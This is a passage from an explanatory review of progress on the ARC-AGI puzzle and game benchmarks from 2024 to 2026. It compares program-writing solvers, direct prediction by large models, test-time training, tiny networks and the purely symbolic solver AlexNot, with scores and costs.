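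Two years later, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The table combines the results of all their methods for writing programs in the 91-function language.

| Solved by | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 65 |
| Direct prediction only | 28 |
| Programs only | 7 |
| Neither | 20 |

By this time the two methods mostly solved the same puzzles, and direct prediction was well ahead. Letting the model also write ordinary Python narrowed the gap, but direct prediction still solved 21 puzzles that programs missed, while programs solved 9 that direct prediction missed. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, direct prediction's lead grew to more than 30 puzzles. The model may have memorised some public puzzles, which could have helped direct prediction more than programs.

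The system found a program that fitted the examples for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but even the best program-writing method solved only 68. In at least 38 cases, a program fitted all the examples and still gave the wrong answer, as the rule about groups of five would on a straight line. The system also found such a program for 27 of the 28 puzzles that only direct prediction solved.

This limits how much a readable program helps an auditor. The program is a faithful explanation of its answer, and anyone can run it on the worked examples, but here a perfect score on those examples was weak evidence that the rule was right. An auditor can see the mistake by reading the program if they know the intended rule, but otherwise they have to guess, as the solver did.

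Being able to check programs also saved computation. If the system stopped once it had two programs that fitted the examples but gave different answers, it used up to 38% fewer model calls without losing accuracy. The researchers also tried an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes and recombines programs and keeps the ones that fit best. Starting from one or two programs the model had already written, it solved nine or ten more puzzles without any more model calls. Without the language model, the search found no program that fitted the examples of any puzzle.

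### From 24% to 91% in a year

The first successful ARC-AGI solvers searched through programs in languages designed for the puzzles. Systems based on neural networks later overtook them, which is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson. But in October 2024, Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning wouldn't be enough without programs. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's contest, gave some support to this view. The best entries using only programs and the best using only direct prediction each scored around 40% on ARC-AGI-1, and all the top entries used both.

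The winners in 2024 and 2025, teams called the ARChitects and NVARC, relied on test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, such a system trains its network a little further on the worked examples. This adapts the network to the new rule but doesn't produce a rule that people can read. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. It had also trained on many artificial puzzles, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that successful entrants used puzzle languages mainly to generate such training data. Writing programs to solve the puzzles was much harder. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports a score of 1.67% after three months of work.

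Some very small networks also did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. It starts with a rough answer and a list of numbers that serves as working memory, then repeatedly updates both. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It searches for the network that gives the shortest description of the puzzle, which extends the preference for short programs to networks. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

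CompressARC shows that a network can learn some new rules from a few examples without pretraining or an explicit program. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), the best recursive network, also trained from scratch, scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 11.67% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later model with 76 million parameters, again trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

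Large general-purpose models improved much faster. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54% by having the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, but the cost rose to $31 per puzzle. A few months later, Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reported 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a method that evolves programs. The same method doubled or tripled the scores of cheaper models.

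In the 2026 contest, four teams' offline systems passed the target of 85% on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this system, several agents based on an open Qwen model independently write and test programs, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The contest allows 12 hours for the 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes each, which is close to the time a person takes.

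Frieder's system shows that writing programs now works well on these puzzles, but the programs may not have been essential to its score. Frieder attributes the score to many choices in design and training, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better without programs. The high scores are also weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. Chollet and colleagues argue that how well current models reason about a subject depends on how well their training covered it. Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still be trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

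### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid and a list of permitted actions but gets no rules or stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people trying the game for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score for a general model on the semi-private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

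Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way, compared with 13% in the official set-up. Two Claude models together reached 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

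Some of the improvement came from better memory rather than from the programs. In the same month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. In the official set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The table shows more recent scores.

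| Model | Keeps only its notes | Keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal. The full test cost about $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra with notes alone and $19,000 when it kept its reasoning, because it repeated less work. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

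ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra described each game with logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented. This supports the view that explicit symbols help solve unfamiliar problems, but also the view that networks can learn to use them without anyone building them in. These notes offer less assurance than the programs in Zeng and colleagues' system, because a model can fail to follow its own rules.

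### AlexNot and the knowledge behind its search

Case and Danger's solver, AlexNot, goes to the other extreme and has no neural network. It uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress the examples, meaning short programs that make few errors. Handwritten pattern-matchers suggest which programs to try, based on the kind of core knowledge the puzzles require. AlexNot also keeps a range of plausible programs instead of only the best one, and people can read all of its reasoning.

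AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the equivalent of 16 out of 120. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. NVARC cost more than 5,000 times as much per puzzle. Case and Danger compare AlexNot's score with those of the top three teams in 2025, although those teams were scored on private puzzles. The third team scored 12.64%. AlexNot is far behind the best systems of 2026.

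AlexNot and NVARC together scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score in 2025. The two scores come from different hidden puzzles, so the difference is only a rough guide to what AlexNot added. Still, it suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC does not, much as Li, Hu and colleagues found with programs and direct prediction. AlexNot takes less than five minutes for all 240 hidden puzzles, so including it adds almost no running time.

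These results show that a purely symbolic search can find some unfamiliar rules with very little computation and no training data, but not that it can do so without prior knowledge. Without a language model, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' evolutionary search solved none of the same 120 puzzles, even though its 91 functions were designed for this kind of puzzle. The two searches differ in several ways, but AlexNot's pattern-matchers are a likely reason for its success. They guide the search, as the neural network does in DreamCoder. A fair account of AlexNot's data efficiency would include this handwritten knowledge, as critics demand for handwritten rules in general.

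Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They also built a version that rediscovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements, so the approach isn't limited to coloured grids. But ARC-AGI suits handwritten pattern-matchers unusually well, because Chollet built the puzzles from a short list of ideas that psychologists had already identified. Before using the approach to find rules in medical records, someone would have to work out which patterns matter there.
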